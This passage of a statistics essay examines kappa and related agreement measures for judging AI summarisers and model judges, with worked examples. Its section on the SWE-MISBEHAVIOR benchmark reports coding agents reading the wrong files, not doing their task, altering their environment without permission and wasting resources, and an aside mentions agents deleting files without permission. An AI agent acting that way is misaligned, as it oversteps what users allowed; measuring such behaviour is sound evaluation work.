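Neither measure can replace kappa for fixed labels. On the refund table, 85% of true pairs and 65% of random pairs match, so KS is 0.20, which is the numerator of kappa. Sigma is 0 because most random pairs match, so a match is never unusual. Braylan and colleagues warn that sigma is unsuitable when there are few possible answers.

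With summaries, the bigger danger is that sigma will be too high. If a summary gets the customer, the product and the complaint right but says that the agent refused a refund when the agent had promised one, it will still be much closer to the judge's text than to texts about other calls. A sigma near 1 shows that the two sides wrote about the same conversation, which is a low standard for a summariser. For the same reason, the distance function with the highest KS is best at telling conversations apart but may not be best at detecting mistakes.

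### Soft kappa

Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, adapt Cohen's kappa to free text by replacing "same label" with a score from 0 to 1 for how far two texts say the same thing. The score comes from an equivalence measure, which may be a formula or a model. Suppose it gives these invented scores for three transcripts:

| | Judge: refund | Judge: late parcel | Judge: lost password |
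|---|---|---|---|
| **Summariser: refund** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Summariser: late parcel** | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Summariser: lost password** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Score each summary against the judge's text for the same transcript. These scores are on the diagonal, and their average is the observed agreement, 0.80.
2. Shuffle the judge's texts, so that most summaries now face a text about another transcript, and score the new pairs.
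3. Repeat the shuffle and average the scores. With enough shuffles, the result approaches the average of the whole table, 0.39. This is the expected agreement.
4. Put both figures into Cohen's formula: (0.80 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.67.

If the texts were yes-or-no labels and the equivalence measure gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, this procedure would produce Cohen's kappa.

A random shuffle can leave a text with its original partner, so expected agreement includes some true pairs. If the analyst excludes them, expected agreement falls to 0.18 and soft kappa rises to 0.76. Excluding them makes a large difference with three transcripts but a negligible one with 200, where only one pair in 200 is true.

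#### Ways to score equivalence

The simplest equivalence measures count shared words or the edits that separate two texts. Embedding measures represent each text as a list of numbers and compare the lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. Entailment measures use a model trained to judge whether one text must be true if another is. Two texts are equivalent if each entails the other, so Wullschleger and colleagues multiply the probabilities of entailment in each direction and take the square root. Suppose the judge's text mentions a complaint and a refund, and the summary mentions only the complaint. The probability that the judge's text entails the summary might be 0.9, but the probability that the summary entails the judge's text might be only 0.1. The omission therefore lowers the score to √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

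A general language model can make the same judgement. The researchers either read off the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" or prompted it to state a probability.

When each text is a list of claims, soft kappa first pairs up the claims to maximise their total score. The score for the two lists is twice that total divided by their combined number of claims. With 30 perfect matches between lists of 40 and 50 claims, this is 60/90, the same as the F1 calculated earlier. But the other ten claims on the shorter list are also paired, and if each of those pairs scores 0.2 for loose resemblance, the total rises to 32 and the list score to 0.71. The shuffled baseline helps correct for this because unrelated lists also gain from loose resemblances.

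#### Tests on skin images and chest X-rays

The researchers tested soft kappa on two datasets that had both free text and fixed labels. From Derm1M, which has captions for skin images, they used 336 images with captions from at least two sources and treated each source as an annotator. In REFLACX, up to five radiologists described each of 109 chest X-rays and also chose abnormalities from a fixed list. Kappa calculated from the fixed labels was 0.191 for the skin images and 0.374 for the X-rays.

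The table shows how far each soft kappa was from these values. The speeds come from a separate experiment with medical terms run on one graphics processor.

| Equivalence measure | Error, skin images | Error, X-rays | Pairs scored per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.174 | 0.375 | – |
| Shared words (Jaccard) | 0.065 | 0.344 | – |
| Edits (Levenshtein) | 0.074 | 0.368 | – |
| Embeddings, PubMedBERT | 0.081 | 0.208 | 1,077 |
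| Embeddings, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.053 | 0.197 | 1,117 |
| Entailment, PubMedBERT | 0.097 | 0.094 | 103 |
| Entailment, mDeBERTa-v3 | 0.072 | 0.282 | 80 |
| Yes/no probabilities, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.076 | 0.344 | 1.7 |
| Yes/no probabilities, MedGemma-4B | 0.005 | 0.258 | 1.3 |
| Stated probability, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.076 | 0.061 | 1.0 |
| Stated probability, MedGemma-4B | 0.139 | 0.129 | 1.0 |

Exact matching found no agreement between the radiologists, so some measure of equivalence is necessary. Wullschleger and colleagues conclude that the best soft measures are accurate enough for practical use. But they identified the best measure for each dataset by comparing it with the fixed labels, and an analyst who had such labels wouldn't need soft kappa. MedGemma's yes/no probabilities were off by 0.005 on the skin images and by 0.258 on the X-rays. Each error is a single difference for a whole dataset, so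 the smaller one may well be luck.

Qwen3.5-9B's stated probabilities and PubMedBERT's entailment scores were the most reliable, with errors below 0.10 on both datasets, but an error of 0.08 or 0.09 is still large when the true kappa is 0.19.

#### Near misses

The researchers also ran experiments with medical vocabularies. They drew pairs of identical concepts, replaced the terms with synonyms to imitate differences in wording, and swapped a known share of the concepts for different ones, so they knew what kappa should be. High agreement was harder to estimate than low agreement with almost every measure.

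They then made the swapped concepts harder to tell apart by choosing close relatives in the vocabulary, broader terms, or terms with similar spelling. On disease names, all three kinds of swap considerably increased the error of the embedding measures, while most other measures hardly changed. The researchers suspect that embeddings capture similarity rather than equivalence. PubMedBERT's entailment scores showed a similar problem with longer definitions. Only Qwen3.5-9B's stated probabilities were both accurate and stable.

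This matters for summaries because their mistakes are often near misses. Suppose a summariser reports the outcome of a refund request correctly for half of the transcripts and reverses it for the other half. An embedding measure might score the correct summaries 0.95, the reversed ones 0.85 and unrelated texts 0.20. Observed agreement would be 0.90 and soft kappa would be (0.90 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.88, even though half the summaries get the outcome wrong. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because the shuffled pairs are unrelated texts rather than near misses.

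#### Cost and length

A language model avoids much of this problem but is about a thousand times slower than embeddings. For 200 transcripts at one pair per second, scoring the true pairs and three shuffles takes 800 comparisons, or about 13 minutes, while scoring every possible pair takes 40,000, or about 11 hours. To reduce computation, Wullschleger and colleagues used only two or three shuffles in their main experiments, switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and left out larger models. They suggest entailment models as a compromise for short texts, since these are 50 to 100 times faster than language models.

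Whether soft kappa works on long texts is unknown. These tests used terms, captions, short findings and definitions of one to three sentences. The researchers expect paragraphs and reports to be harder, because a text with several claims can be partly right. A summary of a customer-service call usually has several claims, so an analyst should first try soft kappa on a sample with known errors. For example, the analyst could reverse the outcome in some of the summaries and check how far the score drops.

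#### What the scale means

Wullschleger and colleagues argue that soft kappa is interpretable with any equivalence measure because it measures how far agreement exceeds chance, but this is only partly true. If a measure compresses all its scores linearly into the range from 0.8 to 1, the chance correction cancels the compression and kappa stays the same. The correction doesn't cancel nonlinear changes to the scale. Suppose all true pairs score 0.70 and all shuffled pairs 0.10, so that soft kappa is 0.67. Squaring every score leaves the order of the pairs unchanged but lowers soft kappa to (0.49 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 0.48. A soft kappa of 0.67 is therefore not comparable with a kappa of 0.67 on yes-or-no labels, or with a soft kappa from a different measure.

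### Which texts should stand in for chance?

Even with a perfect equivalence measure, the analyst has to decide what to compare the summaries with. Suppose the average similarity between the summaries and the judge's texts is 0.70.

| Comparison text | Its similarity to the judge's text | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an unrelated transcript | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Summary of another transcript on the same topic | 0.40 | 0.50 |
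| Generic summary of the same transcript | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The summaries are the same in all three rows. The first baseline tests whether a summary matches its own transcript better than an arbitrary one. A summariser could pass this test by writing "the customer asked for a refund" on every refund call. It could not pass the same-topic baseline that way, because that baseline tests whether the summary captures what distinguishes this refund call from others. The third baseline uses a generic summary, which might contain only what anyone could tell from the call's category and opening lines, and tests whether the summariser adds anything to that.

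Plain shuffling mixes the first two baselines in proportions that depend on the collection. If all the calls are about refunds, every shuffled pair is on the same topic and corrected agreement is 0.50. With two equally common topics, half the pairs are on the same topic, the baseline is 0.25 and corrected agreement is 0.60. With ten, corrected agreement rises to 0.66. A company could therefore improve its summariser's score just by adding calls about other topics to the sample. Shuffling only within topics prevents this, but the analyst must then decide how narrowly to define a topic.

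#### Shuffled baselines in practice

Baselines matter most for measures that give high scores even to unrelated texts. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five small language models answer 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and compared the answers with people's replies. For a shuffled baseline, they compared the replies with answers to other questions. The models' BERTScore F1 was between 85.3% and 86.6%, only one to three percentage points above the baseline. If a score is 0.86 and the baseline is 0.84, corrected agreement is (0.86 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.125.

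Some researchers still report similarity without a baseline. For *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on persuasion and manipulation in teenagers' communication, annotators gave both ratings and free-text answers. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa for the ordered ratings and cosine similarity of embeddings for the free text. Without a baseline, readers can't tell how much of that similarity any two answers would share.

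*BERTScore* (2019) rescales a score R as (R − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random pairs of sentences from the web. This is kappa's formula with a very weak baseline. Customer-service summaries share a vocabulary and style that random web sentences lack, so this rescaling would count that resemblance as agreement. *BERTScore* presents the rescaling only as a way to make scores easier to read. Krishnappa and colleagues point out that shuffling the summaries themselves keeps style and length the same in the shuffled and unshuffled conditions.

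A measure that clearly separates true pairs from shuffled ones may still not distinguish a good summariser from a mediocre one. In the researchers' tests, cosine similarity separated true pairs from shuffled ones by about two standard deviations, but separated the five models by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. BERTScore's precision seemed to rank the models, but most of the difference between them disappeared after the researchers accounted for the length of the answers.

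*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) uses a language model, rather than a similarity score, to judge whether two texts come from the same source. The larger the gap between how often it labels true pairs "same" and how often it labels shuffled pairs "same", the more information the texts share. The choice of baseline matters here too, because a refund call is much easier to tell from a password call than from another refund call.

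#### The generic summary as a rival

Two papers on peer review deal with information that everyone already has. A review can resemble another review just because both repeat the paper's abstract. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes scoring a review by how well a language model can predict a second review from it, and offers a version in which the model also sees a synopsis of the paper. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turn this into a measure called GEM, which is the logarithm of

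(probability of the second review, given the first) / (probability of the second review alone)

In a variant called GEM-S, the model has the synopsis in both cases, so only information beyond the synopsis counts. Suppose the synopsis alone makes the second review 800 times as probable, and the synopsis and the first review together make it 1,000 times as probable. Under GEM-S, the first review then contributes a factor of only 1.25.

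Xu and colleagues found that padding the reviews with meaningless sentences did not significantly raise GEM or GEM-S, but did raise the grades OpenAI's GPT-4o gave. They first had a model rephrase all the reviews to remove differences in style. GEM has no fixed maximum, so its values can't be read as kappas.

A generic summary, like an article's opening sentences, is better treated as a competing summary than as a model of chance, because its author has read at least part of the transcript. Reporting the two similarities, 0.70 and 0.60, side by side is clearer than combining them with kappa's formula, which is better reserved for cases where shuffled texts provide the estimate of chance.

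#### What to publish with the figure

Readers can learn little from a corrected figure for free text without the observed similarity, the baseline and the name of the equivalence measure, including any model version and prompt. They also need to know which texts the analyst shuffled, whether only within topics, and how many times. For a customer-service company, the same-topic baseline is usually the most informative, since the company already knows which calls were about refunds.

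Having a second person summarise some of the transcripts also helps, because two good summaries rarely reach a similarity of 1. If two people's summaries had an average similarity of 0.75, their agreement, corrected for the same-topic baseline, would be (0.75 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.58, and the summariser's 0.50 would look much better against that than against 1.

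## What rare categories do to kappa

People often search large collections of transcripts for rare events. A safety team may want the few runs in which an AI agent deleted files without permission, and a company may want the few calls in which its staff promised something they shouldn't have. When a category is rare, kappa can be low even if the summariser classifies each transcript as well as it would for a common category.

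Suppose a summariser has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so it misses 20% of refund promises and reports a promise in 5% of the transcripts that contain none. Three companies each use it on 10,000 transcripts and differ only in how often their staff promise refunds.

| Prevalence of refund promises | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 4,000 | 800 | 80 |
| Only the summariser says yes | 250 | 450 | 495 |
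| Only the judge says yes | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Both say no | 4,750 | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| Observed agreement | 0.875 | 0.935 | 0.949 |
| Expected agreement | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.934 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

Observed agreement rises as promises become rarer, because the summariser does better on transcripts without a promise and those transcripts become more common. But the agreement expected by chance rises faster. At 1% prevalence, random labelling at the same rates would match the judge on 93.4% of transcripts. The summariser's agreement is only 1.5 percentage points higher, out of a possible 6.6, so kappa is low.

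The numerator of kappa can be written in terms of the three quantities that define the example:

p_o − p_e = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The last factor is 0.75 for all three companies. The rest of the product shrinks as prevalence falls, so the numerator drops from 0.375 to 0.015, a factor of 25. The denominator, 1 − p_e, drops only by a factor of about 7.5, because false alarms keep the summariser's label rate above 5% no matter how rare the promises are. At a prevalence of 0.1%, kappa would be 0.03.

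The false alarms therefore cause most of the drop in kappa. A summariser that caught 80% of promises and raised no false alarms would have a kappa of 0.80 at 50% prevalence and 0.89 at 1%. To keep a kappa of 0.75 at 1% prevalence, the original summariser would have to cut its false alarms from 495 to 33, a specificity of 99.7%.

Very common categories also lower kappa. If 99% of calls contained a promise, the summariser's misses would far outnumber the transcripts without one, and kappa would be 0.07.

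### Small samples and enriched samples

A random sample of 200 transcripts from the third company would contain two refund promises on average. If it contains two and the summariser raises ten false alarms, kappa is 0.27 when the summariser finds both promises, 0.14 when it finds one and −0.02 when it finds neither. Observed agreement falls only from 0.95 to 0.94. Kappa depends largely on two of the 200 transcripts the analyst judged. The sample also has a 13% chance of containing no promises, in which case kappa can't be above 0.

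Estimating sensitivity to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 60 promises, and finding that many by random sampling means judging about 6,000 transcripts. This is why Dubois and colleagues recommend deliberately selecting more of the rare cases. But kappa from such an enriched sample does not apply to the full collection. If the analyst tests the summariser on 100 transcripts with a promise and 100 without, kappa should be near 0.75, but in use it will be 0.22.

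Sensitivity and specificity do carry over to the full collection if the selected transcripts are typical of their kind, which they may not be if the analyst chose flagrant promises or unusually simple calls. If they are typical, the analyst can reconstruct the table for the full collection. Each of the 100 transcripts without a promise represents 99 in the collection, so five false alarms in the sample become 495, and the reconstructed kappa is 0.22.

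Five false alarms are too few to make this calculation precise. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, and over that range kappa falls from 0.46 to 0.11, even if the sensitivity is exact. If the sample had 1,000 transcripts without a promise and 50 false alarms, kappa would range only from 0.18 to 0.28. Splitting the sample evenly between transcripts with and without a promise is therefore a poor use of the judge's time if the aim is to estimate kappa in a collection where promises are rare.

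The analyst seldom knows which transcripts contain a promise until the judge has read them, so it is easier to select by the summariser's answers, for example by taking 100 flagged transcripts and 100 unflagged ones. For the third company, this sample would contain about 14 correct flags, 86 false alarms and usually no missed promises. With none missed, sensitivity would appear to be 100% and kappa would be 0.14.

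Weighting the results back to the full collection corrects this bias on average, but the estimate then depends on which transcripts happen to be sampled. If one of the 100 unflagged transcripts contained a missed promise, it would count as 94 in the full collection, and the estimated sensitivity would drop from 100% to 46%.

### The two paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* (Hertzberg, Xu and Haber, 2006) describes them in terms of how often each rater uses each label. These rates are balanced if both raters use each label about half the time, and symmetrical if both favour the same label.

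In the first paradox, two tables have the same observed agreement, but kappa is much lower in the one where both raters strongly favour the same label. The original refund table has an observed agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.57. If half the 200 calls had contained a promise, and the summariser had missed 15 and invented 15, agreement would still be 0.85, but kappa would be 0.70.

The second paradox concerns raters who favour opposite labels. Both of these tables have 100 items and 60% agreement:

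| | Both favour "yes" | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 25 |
| Only the summariser says yes | 15 | 35 |
| Only the judge says yes | 25 | 5 |
| Both say no | 15 | 35 |
| Label rate for "yes", summariser | 60% | 60% |
| Label rate for "yes", judge | 70% | 30% |
| Expected agreement | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

In the right-hand column, the summariser gives a yes label twice as often as the judge, yet kappa is twice as high. Kappa seems to be higher when the summariser and the judge disagree about how common refunds are.

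This looks less strange once we calculate how often the summariser says yes to each kind of transcript. On the left, it says yes to 64% of the transcripts the judge marks yes and 50% of those the judge marks no, so its answers have little to do with the judge's. On the right, the figures are 83% and 50%. For yes-or-no labels, p_o − p_e is twice the covariance of the two sets of labels, which measures how far they vary together. So if two tables have the same observed agreement, the one with the lower expected agreement has the higher covariance.

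Hertzberg and colleagues argue that agreement between raters with different label rates is less likely to be luck and should therefore count for more. They propose another index, based on a model in which the raters agree systematically on some items and label the rest at random, each at its own rate. This index still has the paradoxes, although they state that it avoids them. It gives 0.13 and 0.33 for the two tables above, a wider gap than kappa's. When the two kinds of disagreement are equally common, the index, Scott's pi and kappa are all equal, so the first paradox remains too.

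#### The highest possible kappa

Kappa can't reach 1 when the summariser and the judge assign labels at different rates. The highest possible observed agreement is the sum of the lower of the two rates for each category, and putting that sum into Cohen's formula gives the highest possible kappa.

For the company with 1% prevalence, the judge labels 1% of transcripts "yes" and the summariser labels 94.25% "no". At these rates, they could agree on at most 95.25% of transcripts, so kappa could be at most 0.28. The summariser's kappa of 0.22 is 79% of this maximum.

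The ceiling is low because the summariser flags nearly six times as many transcripts as the judge, which is its main fault. The 79% is a poor substitute for kappa because dividing by the ceiling removes the penalty for that fault. The ceiling is more useful for diagnosis. When it is low, kappa can't rise much until the summariser changes how often it flags transcripts.

#### Separate figures for yes and no

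In a companion paper, also from 1990, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement separately for each label. Positive agreement is the same as F1, and negative agreement is the same measure calculated for the "no" label.

| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive agreement | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Negative agreement | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

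The two figures show clearly that the high observed agreement at 1% comes almost entirely from transcripts without a promise. Hertzberg and colleagues object that such companion statistics are not based on a model and treat chance arbitrarily. The objection is fair, since a summariser that marked every transcript as containing a promise would have a positive agreement of 0.67 at 50% prevalence. But the two figures are easy to add as a supplement to kappa, and they show which label has poor agreement.

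### When one side always gives the same answer

Kappa is 0 for a summariser that always answers "no", and it is also 0 if the judge gives every item the same label, whatever the summariser does. Suppose the judge says yes to everything and the summariser says yes to a share q of the items. They agree whenever the summariser says yes, so p_o is q. Expected agreement is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0, which is also q, so the numerator of kappa is 0. (If the summariser says yes to everything too, the denominator is also 0 and kappa is undefined.)

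Norman and colleagues used RewardBench as one of their benchmarks for testing models as judges. Its standard loading software puts the better answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always "A", and every model had a kappa of exactly 0. When the researchers randomised the order, the same 21 models had kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

Under the fixed order, expected agreement rises or falls to match observed agreement (it does not always "collapse", as Norman and colleagues say), so kappa is 0. That is the right result for this data, because a model that picked the first answer without reading either would have matched every label. Raw agreement would not have revealed this. If a company tested a summariser only on transcripts known to contain a refund promise, it could measure sensitivity, but kappa would be 0 for the same reason.

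Near-constant labels have almost the same effect. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small language models check a medical chatbot's replies to mental health questions. The checks included whether the reply advised managing symptoms at home and whether it advised laboratory tests or a specialist.

| Pair of models | Home management | Tests or specialist |
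|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 31.1% agreement, kappa 0.00 | 97.6% agreement, kappa 0.00 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 79.0% agreement, kappa 0.48 | 96.2% agreement, kappa 0.38 |

Llama found advice on home management in nearly every reply, and all three models found advice on tests or specialists in almost none. Llama and OLMo agreed on 31% of replies about home management and 98% about tests or specialists, but their kappa is 0 on both questions because Llama's answers don't help to predict OLMo's. OLMo and Qwen agreed slightly less often than Llama and OLMo about tests or specialists, but they picked out some of the same replies. Liu and colleagues conclude from the low kappas that the models don't agree on which replies contain such advice, despite the high percentages.

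#### One response decides

The most extreme case comes from Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They collected 300 chatbot responses to requests for things like financial advice and automated decisions, and translated each response into five other languages. They asked six models whether each version was a refusal, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each model answered across the languages.

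GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer every time, so alpha is undefined. Command-A gave matching answers for 99.89% of pairs and has an alpha of 0.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 99.88%, has an alpha of 0.86.

These figures are consistent with Command-A answering "refusal" once in about 1,800 answers and Gemini doing so seven times, six for the same response in each of the six languages and once for another response. Gemini's alpha is 0.86 and Command-A's is 0.00 because Gemini recognised one refusal consistently. Alpha reflects a real difference here, but one response is too little evidence for conclusions about a model's reliability.

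Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that alpha and kappa may be deflated when one label dominates, even if the models often match, so they publish raw agreement. But they conclude that the high raw agreement in such cases reflects how common one label is, rather than reliable judgement.

### Blaming rarity for a low kappa

Papers that report a low kappa alongside high agreement often cite Feinstein and Cicchetti. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, is one such paper. Three people labelled 200 agent runs for four kinds of violation, and the researchers compared their majority verdict with the verdicts of three models. The table gives agreement, then kappa.

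| Violation | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the wrong files | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 85.0%, −0.01 |
| Not doing the task | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 70.5%, −0.03 |
| Altering the environment | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 |
| Wasting resources | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

The researchers attribute the kappas near 0 mainly to the rarity of the last two violations. They argue that with so few positives, a handful of disagreements mechanically lowers kappa.

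This is a reasonable account of Claude's result. An agreement of 98% means four disagreements in 200 runs, and a kappa of −0.01 means that Claude and the people never flagged the same run. If they had both flagged just one of the same runs and still disagreed on four others, kappa would have been about 0.32. The sample is too small to establish whether Claude can detect these violations.

Gemini's low kappa for altering the environment is harder to dismiss. The published figures are possible only if one side flagged a single run and the other flagged 14 different runs. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that most disagreements occurred in runs with exceptionally long logs. They suspect that the models lose track of what has happened in these runs. If so, the low kappa reflects a real weakness.

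This matters because the benchmark uses Gemini as its judge. One of the benchmark's main findings is that a coding agent altered its environment without permission in 53% of certain tasks. The comparison of Gemini with people provides no evidence that it can recognise this violation.

Rarity can't explain the rest of the table. DeepSeek disagreed with people about wasted resources in more than half of the runs. For the violation of reading the wrong files, Gemini's figures imply that people gave the less common label to roughly 27 of the 200 runs, and Claude's figures imply that Claude agreed with people on only two or three of those 27. Claude's 85% agreement on this violation is about what it would have achieved by giving every run the more common label, although the paper describes the models' agreement on it as strong.

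#### Judges that accept nearly everything

Agreement can also be high when a model rarely finds fault. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils and then judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers call this agreeableness bias. Combining the models' votes helped a little. The best version rejected a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 models objected to it. The researchers didn't publish kappas, but kappa can be calculated from these rates and the 7.5% base rate.

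| | Valid feedback accepted | Invalid feedback caught | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the limits above | 96% | 25% | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Rejection by any four models | 95.5% | 30.9% | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 0% | 0.925 | 0 |

A judge that accepted all feedback would agree with the experts more often than any of the others, and kappa correctly ranks it last. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and a typical model have nearly the same kappa, although Gemini catches at least twice as much bad feedback and rejects about four times as much good feedback. Anyone choosing between them needs to know what share of bad feedback each one catches and what share of good feedback it rejects.

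### Is a low kappa unfair?

Gwet, who devised AC1, thinks that kappa and pi go wrong when a category is very rare or very common. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters assess 125 people. Both say yes to 118 and they disagree on the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests. Kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94.

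Gwet also has a more general argument. If each rater is as accurate on positive items as on negative ones, and their errors are independent, the rate at which they agree doesn't depend on prevalence. For example, two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items in any collection, but their kappa is 0.64 when half the items are positive and 0.07 when 1% are. Since the raters' accuracy is the same in both cases, Gwet concludes that kappa's estimate of chance agreement must be wrong when prevalence is very low or very high.

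Werner Vach defended kappa in 2005, arguing that its dependence on prevalence does not matter. The case for kappa is that it describes the labels in a particular collection, and the same skill produces less informative labels when positives are rare. For example, when 1% of items are positive, a rater who is right 90% of the time is wrong about 92% of the items it marks positive. In Gwet's table, seven people received a "no" from one rater and none received it from both, so the table gives no evidence that either rater can recognise a "no".

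The refund summariser has the same problem. At 50% prevalence, 94% of its flags are right. At 1%, only 80 of the 575 transcripts it flags contain a promise, which is 14%. The low kappa of 0.22 is appropriate here, because if the company paid refunds based on the summaries, 495 of the 575 payments would go to customers who had been promised nothing.

A summariser with a kappa of 0.22 may still be very useful. Staff who read only the 575 transcripts it flagged would find 80 of the 100 promises while reading less than 6% of the collection. A more cautious summariser that found only 13 promises but raised no false alarms would have almost the same kappa, 0.23. The cautious summariser would be better for automatic payments but much worse for finding promises, since it would miss 87 of them.

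Gwet is right that kappa doesn't measure skill alone, so it is a poor way to compare summarisers tested on collections with different prevalences. Sensitivity, specificity and their average, balanced accuracy, are better for this. Balanced accuracy is 0.875 for all three companies. Kappa is more useful for judging how far to trust a summariser's labels in one collection, as long as the sample has the same prevalence.

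### Other coefficients on the same tables

Researchers who distrust kappa for rare categories often use Bennett's S, AC1 or F1 instead. The table compares the refund summariser with one that always answers "no". The refund summariser's score comes first in each cell.

| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.875 / 0.50 | 0.935 / 0.90 | 0.949 / 0.99 |
| Kappa | 0.75 / 0 | 0.68 / 0 | 0.22 / 0 |
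| S | 0.75 / 0 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.98 |
| AC1 | 0.75 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.86 / 0 | 0.71 / 0 | 0.24 / 0 |

At 1% prevalence, S and AC1 both rank the useless summariser above the one that finds 80% of the promises. S ranks them this way at any prevalence below about 6%. Neither coefficient shows which label the summariser and the judge agree on, and when a category is rare, nearly all their agreement is on the common label.

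F1 avoids this by ignoring cases that both raters label negative, but its value depends on which label the analyst treats as positive. For a model at the limits that Jain and colleagues describe, F1 is 0.95 if the positive label is "valid" and 0.29 if it is "invalid". Both figures come from the same table, and reporting only the first hides the model's failure to catch bad feedback.

F1 also has no fixed value for a summariser that doesn't read the transcripts. One that marked every transcript yes would score 0.67 at 50% prevalence, 0.18 at 10% and 0.02 at 1%. F1 depends on prevalence much as kappa does. The refund summariser would score about 0.86 on the enriched sample and 0.24 in use, so an analyst who replaces kappa with F1 still has to reweight the sample to match the full collection.

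## Whether the judge is a standard or a second opinion

Kappa stays the same if the summariser and the judge swap roles, but sensitivity and specificity change. In the refund table, treating the summariser as the standard instead of the judge would raise sensitivity from 60% to 75% and lower specificity from 93% to 87.5%.

Kappa's symmetry makes sense when neither rater has a better claim to be right, as with two doctors who diagnose the same patients. It also makes sense when the reference judge is just another reader, such as a second model or an employee who went through each transcript once. But if the judge's answers are treated as correct, misses and false alarms are different mistakes with different consequences. A missed promise leaves a customer without a refund, and an invented one leads the company to pay money it doesn't owe.

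### Measuring accuracy against known answers

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that kappa is the wrong measure when an analyst has the correct labels. They recommend an index that William Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that always gives the same answer. For the refund summariser, J is 0.60 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.53. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it always ranks systems in the same order as J. Here it is 0.77.

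Their argument concerns classifiers that companies use to compare models, for instance to find out which of two models breaks a safety rule more often. If the true rate is x, the classifier reports a rate of

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

When x changes, the reported rate changes by J times as much. If the share of calls with a refund promise rose from 25% to 35%, the refund summariser's figure would rise only from 20% to 25.3%.

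Collot and colleagues object that kappa measures consistency with another source of labels, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. This overstates the contrast between kappa and J, because J also gives no credit to a summariser that always answers "no". They differ in practice because J gives both classes equal weight however rare one is, whereas kappa falls as one class becomes rarer.

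They support their case with two comparisons from industry. In one, two classifiers checked 1,000 responses for violations, and 83 of the responses contained one. The published counts are enough to calculate kappa.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
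| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice, and selecting by accuracy, F1 or kappa would not pick it. But J doesn't account for the noise that false alarms add. The number of responses needed to detect a small difference between two models depends on J divided by the standard deviation of the classifier's yes-or-no answers, a ratio proportional to phi at a given prevalence. At 8.3% prevalence, A needs only about 2% fewer responses than B, and at 1% it would need 11% more.

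The other comparison is less favourable to balanced accuracy. In 1,000 responses containing 200 violations, A found 50 violations and raised 20 false alarms, while B found 40 and raised none. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for A (0.61 against 0.60), but A would need about a third more responses than B to detect the same small difference.

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three classifiers, each of which had to rank five models by how often they broke a rule. The classifier with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They didn't test kappa. The simulation drew sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so half the classifiers were worse than guessing, and an analyst's real candidates would rarely differ so much.

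### When the judge makes mistakes

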